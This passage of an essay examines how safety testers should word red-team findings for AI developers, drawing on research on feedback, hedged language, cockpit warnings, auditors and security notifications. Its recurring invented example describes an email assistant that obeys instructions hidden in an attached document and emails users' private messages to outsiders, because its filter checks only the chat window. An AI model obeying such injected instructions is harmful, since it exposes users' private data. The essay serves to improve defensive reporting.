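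> Your launch checklist requires that the assistant never send private messages to strangers. It sent them in 31 of 50 trials. Switching off email sending would meet the requirement by 14 March, and we will retest the assistant for you. We will not publish anything before then.

In this version, the testers state a standard, a way to meet it and what they intend to do with the result, without any praise. Stating their intentions matters because developers care so much about whether a reporter will go public. A private report and an offer to retest are better evidence of good intentions than a compliment, because the tester has to give something up to make them.

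The kind of fault testers find with the company may also matter. Rösler et al. (2021) suggest that criticising a group for a lack of competence, rather than a lack of morality, might reduce defensiveness even when the critic is an outsider. Safety findings can sound like moral accusations. An engineer has less reason to resent "the filter misses attachments" than "the company put its users at risk". The second statement may also be true, though, and sometimes a board needs to hear it.

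The assurance is harder to transfer. Yeager and colleagues gave their notes only to pupils with B and C averages, because they expected weaker pupils to find the promise insincere and the strongest to see little room for improvement. A tester who offers the same assurance about a fault that nobody knows how to fix fully also risks sounding insincere. Telling the engineers "I believe in you" would also sound patronising from someone who knows the system less well than they do. A workable fix, or an example of another team that solved the problem, would probably reassure them more.

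Lombard and colleagues observe that social psychologists have mostly studied feedback from people in power to their subordinates. A teacher grades the pupil, but an outside evaluator may depend on the developer for access and for the next contract, and so may have more reason for distrust than the developer does. In one of Lombard and colleagues' experiments, people in power who asked for feedback and then openly ignored it caused more concern about bias than those who never asked. Yeager and colleagues speculate that a teacher whose suggestions are ignored may give less rigorous criticism next time. If testers respond similarly, a developer who ignores a few reports may get milder ones later and mistake them for good news.

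The biggest difference is that companies can reject the standard itself. The students had no say in what the journal would publish, and the pupils had a marking scheme in front of them. A developer can accept that the testers mean well and still think that 31 failures in 50 artificial trials are tolerable, or that the testers' threshold is arbitrary. Explaining the testers' motive doesn't resolve that disagreement. Measuring the model against the company's own published commitments helps, because the company can't easily call those unreasonable. But testers can't use those commitments to show that the company's standard is too low.

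## When tact hides the message: appraisals and cockpit warnings

A developer can't accept or dispute a safety finding without understanding it. The critics in the experiments on praise and trust were explicit, so their criticism was easy to understand. Other critics soften the criticism itself, writing that a safeguard "could be stronger" when they mean that it failed. Readers then conclude that it works but could be better. Much of the evidence for this kind of softening comes from managers appraising their staff and pilots warning their captains.

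### Managers who thought they had been clear

INSEAD Knowledge's *How managers self sabotage when giving negative feedback* describes an imaginary manager whose employee keeps missing deadlines. She tells him she is pleased with his progress but would like him to work on his "time management skills". She believes she has told him that his lateness is hurting the whole department and that "Meeting deadlines is not optional". He leaves thinking his work is good enough, apart from a few minor issues.

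Researchers call it feedback inflation when an employee takes feedback to be more favourable than the manager intended. The usual explanation is that managers sugarcoat criticism on purpose to avoid conflict. Schaerer, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals*, argued that managers also inflate feedback by accident. People overestimate how well others can read their thoughts, a bias psychologists call the illusion of transparency. A manager who feels strongly that someone's work is poor therefore assumes that this has come across.

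Schaerer and colleagues ran six studies with 1,883 participants, using both real appraisals and role play. *Are you sugarcoating your feedback without realizing it?* (Schaerer and Swaab, 2019) describes a survey of 173 managers and 566 employees at a multinational nonprofit. The employees rated how well they thought they had done in a recent appraisal, and the managers guessed those ratings. The employees' ratings were higher than the managers guessed, and the gap widened as the feedback became more negative.

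Schaerer and colleagues put the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations in an analysis that included 11 of their own unpublished studies to guard against counting only successful ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, an employee whose manager expects him to report an average appraisal will typically report one at about the 67th percentile. So most managers got much of their message across. A gap of this size won't make a terrible result sound excellent, but it could make an urgent problem sound like one that can wait.

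The researchers tested whether employees were simply flattering themselves and concluded that this did not explain the gap. It is less clear why the gap grows with bad news. An earlier version of the work, *Transparency illusions in performance appraisals* (Schaerer, Swaab and colleagues, 2015), also found that managers predicted employees' impressions better when the feedback was more positive. The researchers think that strong negative feelings make the illusion worse. But the gap may also shrink with good news because an employee who hears that his work is excellent has little room to think it is even better.

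The researchers then tried to close the gap. They gave 117 MBA students an "employee's" scores on various skills and asked them to deliver a review to someone recruited online. They first warned some of the students that their opinions would not be obvious to the employee. The gap disappeared in that group, and also in another study where employees began by asking for the most accurate feedback possible.

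A warning like this could close the gap without making managers any clearer, because managers who expect to be misunderstood will predict that employees have a rosier impression. A third experiment is more convincing because managers could earn $10 if the employee correctly estimated their own rating. Lowering their expectations would not have helped managers earn the money, and they communicated more accurately. Schaerer and colleagues also traced the illusion to managers' indirect wording. It seems that managers can be clear when they have a reason to try, but often don't try because they think they have already succeeded.

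None of these studies isolates the effect of praise, because a manager can inflate feedback by complimenting an employee, choosing vague words or leaving out the worst part. The results are evidence that indirect criticism weakens the message, and they don't contradict Prochazka and colleagues' finding that praise around fixed, explicit corrections did no harm.

Testers probably have the same blind spot as managers. A tester who has spent weeks watching an assistant leak private messages may think "concerning behaviour in some scenarios" is a strong phrase because it reminds them of the leaks, but an executive who hasn't seen the leaks has only the phrase to go on. The tester won't notice the problem by rereading the draft, because they already know what it means. Schaerer and Swaab advise managers to ask employees to repeat the feedback in their own words, and a tester could ask the same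 of a colleague who hasn't seen the trials.

### Doubt or tact

Schaerer and Swaab also advise against the phrase "a real possibility", which people take to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. People also use probability words to be polite. Someone who tells you that your bad breath is "possibly" the reason people avoid you is probably sure of it. *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) gives this example and cites a count of American English speech in which 39% of probability words served to protect somebody's feelings or standing.

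To find out how listeners handle this, they asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor saying they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same for deafness, which was about as common in France. Participants judged how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They also said whether the doctor had used "possibly" because he was unsure or because he wanted to break the news tactfully. The table shows the average of the probabilities that participants judged the best match.

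| How participants understood "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| As doubt | 57% (669 people) | 55% (324 people) |
| As tact | 71% (141 people) | 74% (486 people) |
| All participants | 59% | 67% |

Participants thought deafness more likely than insomnia, although the doctor had used the same word for both. Almost all of the difference arose because more of them suspected the doctor of being tactful about deafness (60%) than about insomnia (17%). The 60% who suspected tact about deafness put its probability at 74%, and the other 40% put it at 55%. Together these give an average of about 66%, very close to the actual average. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, the two estimates were nearly the same.

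Suppose the testers of the invented email assistant write that it "will possibly forward private messages to strangers" when someone hides instructions in an attachment, and engineers interpret "possibly" as these participants did. An engineer who takes it as doubt will estimate a failure rate of around 55%, and one who takes it as tact will estimate about 74%. The true figure was 31 out of 50, or 62%, so neither is far wrong. But the testers could have written the same sentence after 5 failures in 50 because they were unsure how often attackers would succeed, and both engineers would then greatly overestimate the problem. They could also have written it after 48 failures to be kind, and both engineers would then underestimate it. The engineers can't distinguish these cases from the wording, but they could if the testers reported the count, such as "31 of 50".

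This experiment complicates the case against tact. Softening doesn't always dilute a message, since people who suspected it raised their estimates. Many listeners evidently know that bad news is often phrased politely and correct for it. But they do this whether or not the speaker was being polite, so a tester who is really uncertain may sound alarming. Using numbers doesn't fully prevent this. According to *Direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, listeners who thought a speaker was polite or cautious also adjusted numerical expressions of risk upwards. A count of failures that have already happened probably leaves less room for this than a forecast does.

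The participants were also interpreting a doctor in an imagined scene, and people who deliver bad news in real life may not hedge this way. In a preregistered experiment in *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty*, participants played a health specialist and wrote a letter about a diagnosis to either the patient or the patient's family doctor. Letters to patients were longer and contained more phrases such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but no more hedges such as "possibly". In eight preregistered experiments with 4,143 participants, Clelland likewise found that people with uncertain, threatening news tend to be subtly indirect instead of using words like "possibly". They also use "some" or "many" to play down how likely the bad outcome is.

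"Some" may therefore be a more serious problem in a red-team report than "possibly". "The assistant leaked messages in some trials" is true whether it leaked them in 2 trials out of 50 or in 31, and readers have no particular reason to suspect that the writer chose "some" to be tactful.

### Suggestions that captains did not take up

Bonnefon later reviewed this research with Aidan Feeney and Wim De Neys in *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings* (2011). They argue that confusion about what someone means can be useful when little is at stake but dangerous in an emergency, and that high-stakes situations are the most likely to produce it. "The more serious the situation, the more likely you are to be polite", Feeney told the National Post.

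In *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, a report for NASA, Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986) analysed 1,725 utterances from the cockpit voice recorder transcripts of eight airline accidents. They scored each utterance for mitigation, the linguistic term for softening. On their scale, "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" is somewhat softened, and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" is highly softened. A separate category covers aggravated speech, such as an order to close "that damn window right now". Six airline professionals scored a sample of the utterances and agreed with the researchers 80% of the time, which only just met the usual standard for such scales.

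Crew members softened their requests to superiors more than superiors softened requests to them. Crews were also less likely to pick up a new subject if the speaker had softened it. The 62 suggestions that needed the captain's approval before anyone could act on them are the most relevant to safety findings. The ones captains did not take up were more softened on average than the ones they did (p = 0.008), which implies a difference of at least 0.6 standard deviations. Goguen and colleagues compared average softening, not acceptance rates, so their result doesn't show how much more likely a captain is to accept a blunt suggestion.

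Goguen and colleagues concluded that too much softening can harm a crew's performance. That may be right, but their data have other explanations. First officers will soften ideas they are unsure of, and those ideas will be worse on average, so a good captain would reject more of them on their merits. A domineering captain could also make his crew more deferential and ignore them however they spoke. The 62 suggestions came from only eight crews, so a few such captains would affect the results. Every flight in the sample ended in an accident, so nobody can tell from it whether crews that landed safely spoke more directly. For this reason, they recommended testing directness in flight simulators.

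Goguen and colleagues also found that crew members softened their requests less in emergencies. But the researchers counted a problem as an emergency only once the whole crew, which in practice meant the captain, was paying attention to it. The crew members were therefore speaking more plainly after the captain had noticed the danger, when they no longer needed to get his attention.

### The first officer's warnings on Flight 90

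One of the eight accidents was the crash of Air Florida Flight 90 in Washington on 13 January 1982. The Boeing 737 took off in a snowstorm with ice on its wings, struck a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people, four of them on the bridge. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the cockpit conversation in its report, *Air Florida, Inc. Boeing 737-222, N62AF, Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982).

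About eleven minutes before takeoff, the first officer asked the captain whether he saw "this difference in that left engine and right one". The captain said yes, and the first officer guessed that hot exhaust from the aircraft ahead was the cause. As the plane began to accelerate, the first officer, who was flying, said, "that don't seem right, does it?" and a few seconds later, "that's not right". "Yes it is, there's eighty," the captain answered, apparently reading out their speed in knots. "Naw, I don't think that's right," said the first officer. About nine seconds later he added, "maybe it is", and after the captain called out 120 knots, "I don't know." By the crew's figures, they could still have stopped at any speed up to 138 knots.

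Pilots now learn from these remarks as an example of softened speech, and Aero Crew News' *Mitigated Speech on the Flight Deck* uses the flight as its case. But "that's not right" is hardly polite. The first officer didn't say what was wrong or what the captain should do about it, and he never suggested abandoning the takeoff. According to *Boeing 737-200*, an account by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, investigators believed he meant the slow acceleration, the quiet engines or the position of the thrust levers.

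The captain also had a reason to disagree. Ice had probably blocked the probes that fed the thrust gauges, and the gauges appeared to show exactly the setting the crew had chosen. He was weighing a vague unease against a normal reading, much as OpenAI did in April 2025 when some testers thought an update to its GPT-4o model seemed slightly off but other test results looked good. The first officer's "maybe it is" is ambiguous in the same way as the doctor's "possibly". He may have been deferring to his captain, or the captain may have half convinced him. The first officer had not been consistently cautious either, since he had said during the wait that the wingtips would shed their ice on takeoff.

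A more exact warning might have been "We're accelerating too slowly. Stop." No one can know whether it would have saved the flight. The NTSB's list of probable causes included the captain's failure to reject the takeoff "when his attention was called to" the abnormal readings, but not the first officer's wording. This implies that the Board thought the captain had heard enough to act.

### What aviation changed

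The changes that the FAA credits to the Flight 90 crash were mainly about ice. The agency tightened the rules for taking off in snow, published guidance on de-icing, and had aircraft manuals rewritten. The old manual for this model said that the engine anti-ice system should be on when crews expected icing "during takeoff or initial climb", which left its use on the ground unclear. The new wording required it in all ground and flight operations in icing conditions, and defined those conditions on the ground as 50°F or below with visible moisture. The best-documented change of language after the crash was therefore to an instruction, which now gave pilots a threshold they could check instead of relying on their judgement.

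Goguen and colleagues mention that several NTSB reports had recommended assertiveness training for crews, including one in 1979, three years before Flight 90, on a crash in Portland, Oregon. Airlines introduced such training, but when the Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Polite Misunderstandings* summarised Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys's review in 2011, it was not yet clear whether the training worked. Flying has become safer since 1982, but better de-icing and better manuals would have helped too, so the improvement doesn't show whether teaching people to be blunt prevents accidents.

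### Softening for the critic's own comfort

Managers also avoid plain criticism, even though they outrank the people they appraise and so have less reason than first officers to be deferential. *Constructive Feedback* notes that people often avoid giving critical feedback. It cites a survey of 899 full-time employees in which 72% said that such feedback from managers would help their careers and was currently lacking.

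Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, as in "keeping mum". One explanation is that messengers want to look good, since people may dislike whoever brings bad news. Dibble (2018), cited in *Eliciting Advice Instead of Feedback Improves Developmental Input*, argues that the effect can also reflect concern for the recipient and the messenger's private discomfort. The MUM effect differs from the illusion of transparency, in which managers mean to be clear and fail. The two probably reinforce each other, because a vague sentence is easier to write if you believe the reader will understand it anyway.

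The MUM effect is a reason to be suspicious when testers say they soften findings for the developer's benefit. A tester who has to face the same engineers next week, or who hopes for another contract, benefits from a pleasant report even if it leads to fewer fixes. Engineers may take softened news better, but testers who are uncomfortable giving bad news also have a motive to believe this.

The effect can also occur after the tester has finished. An engineer who summarises a red-team report for a director, and a director who summarises it for the leadership, are both giving bad news to someone with power over them. "31 of 50 trials" might become "a majority of trials", then "some trials", and finally "some remaining issues with attachments". Each phrase is true, but the leadership receives a vague version of the tester's blunt report.

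### Courtesy without vagueness

People who favour a positive summary can fairly object that all of this concerns vague criticism. The imaginary manager never told her employee that he had to meet his deadlines, and the first officer never told the captain to stop. A report can be courteous and still state the finding exactly. The INSEAD Knowledge article itself maintains that managers can be clear and direct while remaining respectful. In the letter-writing experiment, people apologised more to patients without hedging more, so courtesy and vagueness don't have to go together. Compare two ways of reporting the fault in the email assistant:

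> The assistant performs well overall, though it might benefit from some further hardening against certain kinds of attached content.

> Thank you for answering our questions so quickly. In 31 of 50 trials, the assistant followed instructions hidden in an attached document and emailed the user's private messages to an outside address. We recommend switching off email sending before release.

Both are polite. In the first, the testers soften the fault, its frequency and the request, so an executive who read it could reasonably approve the launch. In the second, they soften none of these, and they thank the developers for something that really happened and has no bearing on how serious the fault is.

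This objection largely succeeds against the claim that politeness itself is the problem. It is a weaker defence of how people actually write, because the managers Schaerer and colleagues studied also thought they were being clear. A tester who tries to be both kind and exact may be kind but inexact without noticing. Fixed severity ratings, such as those METR used in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, give some protection. Exact counts and a named action also help, and they are harder to lose when somebody shortens the text.

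Testers also have advantages that pilots and managers lack. They report in writing, have days instead of seconds to choose their words, and can answer questions from developers who don't understand. A red-team report that includes the prompts, outputs and number of failures is far more exact than most appraisals. The evidence on tact therefore applies more to an executive who reads a one-paragraph summary than to an engineer who reads the full record.

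However, stating a finding exactly won't make people believe it. In all three studies in *The future of feedback*, people who received negative or mixed feedback doubted that it was accurate. The captain of Flight 90 also understood what his first officer was saying, but contradicted him.

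## Managers who ignore auditors' warnings

Internal auditors check their company's projects and tell managers when something is going wrong, but managers often carry on regardless. The information systems researchers Keil and Robey named this the deaf effect in 1999, after interviewing auditors who had warned about troubled software projects. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors*, a later study of the problem, reports that managers had ignored these warnings and that in the worst cases the auditors had lost their jobs.

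The deaf effect is a decision-maker's failure to heed a credible warning about a project. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) applies the term to managers who don't hear the bad news, who ignore it, or who overrule it, as the captain of Flight 90 overruled his first officer. Praise might make a manager who resists a warning more receptive, but it only gives a manager who hasn't noticed the warning yet more to read.

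Internal auditors, like red teams, examine other people's work, often shortly before a launch, and usually can't stop the project themselves.

### The pension project

Most of the experiments on the deaf effect use the same invented case. Participants imagine they are a senior vice president at a large insurer, in charge of a system called PENSION-VIEW that will show citizens all their pension information in one place. The insurer expects to gain €60 million if it is first to offer this and the service is reliable, but nothing if the system is late or is unreliable in its first month. Shortly before the launch, an internal auditor called Mr Johnson reports serious weaknesses in how the team tested the exchange of data with other systems. He advises redirecting the project instead of continuing as planned. Participants then rate how strongly they agree with a statement that they will certainly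 continue.

An AI company close to a release is in a similar position, with competitors behind it, a date to meet and testers who say the product isn't ready. The case used in these experiments has no clear right answer. Suppose a manager thinks the system has a 60% chance of working if it launches now, while redirecting the project would make it reliable but leave only a 50% chance of launching in time. Continuing is then worth €36 million on average and redirecting €30 million, so a manager who cares only about this money should ignore Mr Johnson. This calculation leaves out the customers who would see the wrong pension figures, as a developer's might leave out its users. The experiments therefore measure whether people heed a warning, which isn't always the same as deciding well.

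### Partners and opponents

Nuijten (2012), in *Deaf Effect for Risk Warnings*, set out to explain why managers ignore even credible messengers. One possible reason is that they see the auditor as somebody who wants to expose their failures. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, tested this in two experiments. When participants saw the messenger as a collaborative partner, they considered the warning more relevant, thought the project riskier and were less willing to continue with it than when they saw him as an opponent.

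Researchers later gave the pension case to 88 American managers and 170 students at two Belgian universities. Some read that Mr Johnson had a long history of helping project teams manage their risks, and that managers treated him as a "TRUSTED PARTNER". Others read that he had a long history of embarrassing project owners, and that managers treated him as an "OPPONENT WHO IS NOT TO BE TRUSTED" (capitals in the original). Half also read that most of their fellow project owners redirect projects in these circumstances and that the participants should do the same.

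The table shows how much each change altered participants' willingness to continue, in standard deviations. The figures are calculated from the published coefficients, assuming equal group sizes.

| Change | Managers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Johnson is a partner, not an opponent | −0.62 | −0.72 |
| Mr Johnson says that peers would redirect | −0.14 | −0.08 |

The second row counts only the message's effect through participants' beliefs about what their peers would do, which is the only effect the researchers claim. Even this small effect is uncertain, because the researchers could only measure those beliefs, not assign them at random. Some participants may have decided to redirect first and then assumed that their peers would agree.

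On these numbers, managers' relationship with the auditor mattered several times as much as the wording of his warning. But the comparison is lopsided, because the researchers changed the relationship far more than the wording. They all but told one group not to trust Mr Johnson. They also told that group that he "does not add any value", which would be a reasonable ground for discounting his warning. To separate the effect of disliking an auditor from that of thinking him incompetent, they would have needed one whom managers dislike but who is usually right, which is how a good red team might look to the engineers whose systems it attacks.

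The researchers also asked ten heads of internal audit in the Netherlands and Belgium what determines whether the message about peers works. All ten mentioned a culture in which managers don't compete with each other, nine the auditor's relationship with the manager, seven incentives, and only four the message itself. These counts are rough, since the auditors came from one researcher's network and were discussing a single technique. One auditor compared the technique to a mountain stage of the Tour de France, where hearing that a rival is about to give up can spur a cyclist on. AI developers also compete, so telling one company that another has delayed a release might encourage it to launch first. The message might work better on a company like the Chinese e-commerce firm that planned to be the second least compliant on AI safety, because such a company has to know what the others are doing.

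An auditor can shift between being a manager's partner and opponent. *Partners or opponents* (Nuijten, Keil and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with auditors about ten cases in which a manager had ignored them. What the auditors did next changed the relationship, sometimes because they acted as inspectors and sometimes as consultants. The deaf effect, meaning the manager's failure to heed warnings, eventually ended in all ten cases, which suggests that the sample is missing managers who never listened. The study also includes only the auditors' accounts, and managers might have described the same events very differently.

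### Gains, losses and control

Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur also varied gain or loss framing, describing the same choice by what would be gained or by what would be lost. Suppose the company behind the invented email assistant has 1,000 trial customers and expects 100 to leave if it holds the release. The testers could write that holding the release "keeps 900 customers" or that it "loses 100". People often take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, so an executive who reads the second version might be more tempted to gamble on a launch that could keep all 1,000.

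Loss framing weakened the partner's advantage in the experiments. Participants may have listened less to partners or more to opponents, and only the first would be a reason for testers to avoid talking about losses.

This evidence concerns gain framing, which is different from praise or a positive summary. Gain framing describes the consequences of a decision and needn't include anything favourable about the product or the team. "Fix this by 14 March and the launch can go ahead" is a gain frame that contains no compliment. A tester could also praise the team and then describe what the company stands to lose.

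The relationship mattered more when participants felt they had a lot of control over the project. If this is also true in AI companies, being on good terms with a tester would influence an engineer who can fix a fault alone more than one who has to ask to delay the release.

### Favours from a coach and from a police officer

Guides for auditors now often recommend acting like a coach instead of a police officer. *The joint effects of internal auditors' approach and persuasion tactics* (Brown and Fanning, 2019) reports two experiments on how managers respond to each kind of auditor. In some versions the auditor also did the manager a favour, such as skipping the standard investigation of an error too small to matter.

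The favour made managers agree more with a coach's advice and less with a police officer's. Brown and Fanning explain this by expectancy confirmation, the idea that people respond better when someone behaves as they expect. A favour fits what managers expect of a coach, but one from a police officer may make them wonder what he wants.

This result is the most useful one in the audit research for anyone thinking of opening a red-team report with praise. Praise is also a small kindness, and developers will probably interpret it according to who gives it. An engineer who talks to a government tester every week will likely take "the chat filter held up well" as the tester's honest opinion. If the same sentence comes from a researcher who has spent a year publicly attacking the company, the engineer may see it as a tactic and trust the rest of the report less. Praise could therefore backfire for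 the testers who expect resistance and so are most tempted to use it.

Teachers in clinical education, by contrast, think the feedback sandwich helps most at the start of a relationship. The two ideas are compatible, because a stranger isn't an opponent. A researcher who writes to a company for the first time has no reputation as either a coach or a police officer, so Brown and Fanning's result doesn't settle how the company would take the researcher's compliments.

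Praise may have a weaker effect than a favour in both directions, because skipping an investigation saves the manager work and a compliment doesn't. Brown and Fanning also measured whether managers agreed, not whether they acted. Their favour would be awkward to copy in AI safety, because the tester would have to leave minor faults out of the report. Retesting a fix at short notice would be a safer favour, since it doesn't change the findings.

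Managers can also agree with an auditor for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. In another experiment, 133 managers and other business professionals on an executive course read a case and heard from an internal auditor. They agreed more with a likeable auditor who organised his argument by theme, whether his information supported his position relatively well or relatively badly. A likeable tester might therefore persuade managers to act on a weak finding, and the company's engineers would spend their time on the wrong fault.

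### When the board backs the auditor

Developers might still act on a red team's findings even if they can't be brought to like the team. Verbraak-Kolevska (2018), in *Internal Audit Effectiveness*, gave the pension case to 93 accounting postgraduates in Belgium, who had about three months' work experience on average. Fifteen gave unusable answers, which left 78. Some read that the insurer's executive board cared a great deal about audit recommendations and followed them up personally, while others read that it ignored them. As before, the case presented Mr Johnson as either a partner or an opponent.

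On average, the board's support made no difference to whether students wanted to continue (its standardised coefficient was −0.003, compared with −0.414 for the relationship). But support made students more willing to heed an opponent and less willing to heed a partner. A rough calculation from the coefficients suggests that the relationship mattered about three times as much when the board ignored audits as when it backed them.

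An unpopular auditor understandably needs the board's support, but it is harder to see why that support would hurt a popular one. Verbraak-Kolevska points out that describing a strict board may draw attention to what happens to managers who ignore an audit, which would be a kind of loss framing. This would fit the earlier finding that loss framing weakens the partner's advantage, but nobody has tested this explanation. The result could also be due to chance, since each of the four groups had only about 20 students and the interaction between support and relationship just reached statistical significance (p of about 0.04).

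The null result is compatible with the view that authority matters more than wording. The experiment tests whether people are more receptive to an auditor when they know he has powerful supporters, but not what happens when those supporters use their power. The students read two or three sentences about a board that would never ask them anything. A real board can demand to know in a month why nothing has changed, and it can stop the project.

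### Telling managers why the fault exists

Testers have more control over what goes into a report than over their reputation or the company's board. Farkas, Hirsch and Kokina (2019), in *Internal auditor communications*, gave 228 experienced managers an audit finding and randomly varied whether the auditor was a man or a woman, whether the finding came by email or videoconference, and whether it included the problem's root cause.

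Managers thought more highly of a report when it named the root cause, and more highly of the auditor when the report came by email. The email result is mildly encouraging for people who write red-team reports. The auditor's gender made no significant difference.

Farkas and colleagues found that managers who thought better of the auditor agreed more with the recommendations, but those who thought better of the report were more likely to implement them. If the same holds for AI developers, a tester who wants fixes should work on the analysis before worrying about seeming pleasant, because praise seems more likely to improve developers' opinion of the tester than of the report.

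One experiment is limited evidence for that conclusion. Farkas and colleagues randomly assigned the root cause but not the managers' opinions, so conscientiousness may explain why some managers both admired the report and wanted to fix the problem. "Implementation" here presumably also means what managers said they would do.

Still, naming the cause of a problem can help prevent it from recurring. *Audit Reports*, a 2016 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, gives the example of a city-owned sports centre whose contractor left $242,890 out of its annual revenue report. The auditors had worked out that nobody was taking much care over the reports because revenue was far below the level at which the contractor would have to share it. They recommended a standard template and an annual check, which should also prevent mistakes the next year, rather than just asking for a corrected figure.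 Similarly, a developer who learns only that 31 of 50 attacks succeeded may block those 31 and leave the underlying weakness in place.

### Why audit reports include what works

The IIA's guide also told auditors to report good news. It listed "failing to acknowledge satisfactory performance" among the pitfalls of report writing, along with serious errors and late delivery. The institute replaced its old standards in 2024 but kept this principle. The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024), which compares the old and new standards, says auditors' conclusions include "reporting when processes are effective". PwC's *A chance to reframe Internal Audit* says final reports are required to acknowledge effective processes. *Internal Audit Reporting* (Seeuws, 2026), a presentation by an IIA vice president, says the institute's newest guide encourages "balanced reporting, including good practices and improvements".

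The main reason for auditors to report what works as well as what fails is accuracy. Boards use audit reports to find out which of the company's safeguards they can rely on. If an auditor examines ten safeguards and reports only that two failed, the board can't tell whether the other eight passed or the auditor never looked at them. The old standards called a report objective if it was unbiased and rested on a "balanced assessment" of everything relevant that the auditor knew. An auditor who follows that definition and finds nothing that works has no good news to report, whereas the feedback sandwich would still require praise before and after the criticism.

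Accurate good news can also support a diagnosis, as the chat-window result does once the testers of the invented email assistant add a cause to their finding:

> This finding is critical. In 31 of 50 trials, the assistant followed instructions hidden in an attached document and emailed the user's private messages to an outside address. It refused all 50 times when we typed the same instructions into the chat window. The filter that blocks such requests checks the chat window but not attachments.

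The favourable second sentence is the evidence for the third.

The auditors' rules cover courtesy and tone as well as accuracy. The 2016 guide's outline for a report includes a part called "recognition", for positive aspects of the area audited, which can be informative, or "appreciation of cooperation", which is only courtesy. This part comes before the overall rating and the findings, so a manager who reads the report in order sees the pleasant part first. The guide asks for a constructive tone, and even suggests that a good report can help to market the audit department. It relies partly on ratings to keep the message clear, and says that auditors should define the rating criteria and apply them consistently.

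The IIA's rules are professional convention and don't show that balanced reports lead to more fixes. They do show that a profession with long experience of unwelcome findings considers reporting good news compatible with speaking plainly. Under the IIA's *Conformance Readiness Assessment* (2024), auditors must communicate truthfully even in difficult situations, and the head of audit must make sure they feel supported when their results are unfavourable.

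Auditors also don't depend on persuading managers. As Seeuws explains, they must keep checking whether managers have carried out the agreed actions, and if managers accept a risk that exceeds what the organisation tolerates, they must tell the board. AI red teams often have no such way to go over the head of a manager who won't listen, so they may be tempted to rely on charm instead.

### From the pension case to a real release

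The participants in the pension experiments had nothing at stake. A manager who ticks "strongly disagree" next to a sentence about continuing a fictional project doesn't have to explain a delay to the sales department. The answers are only statements of intention, which tend to be firmer when they have no consequences. The experiments also didn't vary praise, so they bear on positive summaries mainly by suggesting that a reader's opinion of the critic changes the effect of the criticism.

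Mr Johnson the partner had a "long history" of collaboration and had earned his reputation by helping project owners to succeed. A tester can't acquire that history in an opening paragraph, so a single positive summary is a much weaker treatment than the one these researchers tested. Testers could try to build a similar reputation over several reports by answering engineers' questions quickly, retesting fixes and perhaps offering occasional praise.

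When an executive uses an employee's summary of safety findings to decide on a release, the executive's relationship with that employee may be what matters. A red team that gets on badly with the engineers could still get a hearing if the employee trusts it, while being on excellent terms with everybody could stop helping once someone else passes on its findings.

In the experiments, partners and opponents also gave the same warning. In real life, the MUM effect may lead a trusted partner to soften it, and managers might then listen carefully to someone who has left out the most serious part.

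None of this research can show whether a manager who promised to act would have done so, because PENSION-VIEW did not exist and there was nothing to fix. By contrast, researchers who warn website operators about security faults can scan the sites again a few weeks later and count how many operators fixed them.

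## Website operators told of security and privacy faults

Researchers have run several large trials in which they write to the operators of faulty websites, vary the message and count the fixes. The trials closely resemble red-team reporting, because an outsider sends an organisation an unwelcome finding and somebody there decides whether to spend time on it.

The researchers in these trials compared legal, privacy, technical and reputational reasons for fixing a fault, and one team tried a friendlier tone, but none of them praised the operators. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about positive summaries.

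Most of the faults were also simpler than a typical safety finding. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) distinguishes disclosure, in which someone tells a vendor about a new flaw and the vendor works out a remedy, from notification, in which someone tells many operators about a known flaw that their systems still have. These trials mostly concern notification, and operators could often fix the fault by changing a setting or installing an update. A developer who learns that a model leaks private messages is in the vendor's position and may have to work out a new fix.

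### Privacy, law and fines

For *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2021), Maass, Stöver and colleagues wrote to German website owners about Google Analytics, a service that records how people use a site. Google stores each visitor's full IP address unless the owner turns on a particular setting. According to German regulators and a recent court ruling, this breaks the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

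The researchers scanned about 1.3 million sites, found the fault on 12.7% of them, and selected 4,754 sites belonging to 4,594 owners. They looked up the contact details by hand and randomly assigned owners to 18 versions of the message or to a control group that received no message. The message came by email or letter from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group. It described the fault as harmful to visitors' privacy, as a breach of the GDPR, or as a breach that could lead to a fine of up to 4% of annual turnover.

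Owners who had not fixed the fault after a month got a reminder. The table shows the percentage of owners who had fixed it by the time reminders went out and by the end of the study, about eight weeks after the first message.

| Medium and sender | Privacy | GDPR | GDPR and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, private citizen | 20.2 → 36.5 | 36.2 → 51.0 | 35.7 → 51.2 |
| Email, computer scientists | 18.0 → 33.9 | 37.6 → 53.0 | 39.0 → 60.7 |
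| Email, law group | 34.4 → 44.4 | 34.4 → 46.9 | 47.7 → 64.6 |
| Letter, private citizen | 30.8 → 47.1 | 49.5 → 67.0 | 51.6 → 69.1 |
| Letter, computer scientists | 31.5 → 44.2 | 45.4 → 60.2 | 48.1 → 64.6 |
| Letter, law group | 37.5 → 55.3* | 44.4 → 58.7* | 60.6 → 76.3 |

In the control group, 7.0% had fixed the fault before the reminders and 9.2% by the end. Even the weakest version of the message therefore did much better than no message.

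Framing made the largest difference. Before the reminders, 30.4% of owners who read about privacy had fixed the fault, compared with 43.4% of those who read about the GDPR and 49.9% of those who also read about fines. All three differences were statistically significant. More owners fixed the fault after a letter than after an email (44.4% against 33.7%), and more did so when the law group wrote to them than when the computer scientists did (45.0% against 38.6%). The rate for the private citizen, 40.1%, was not distinguishable from that of either group.

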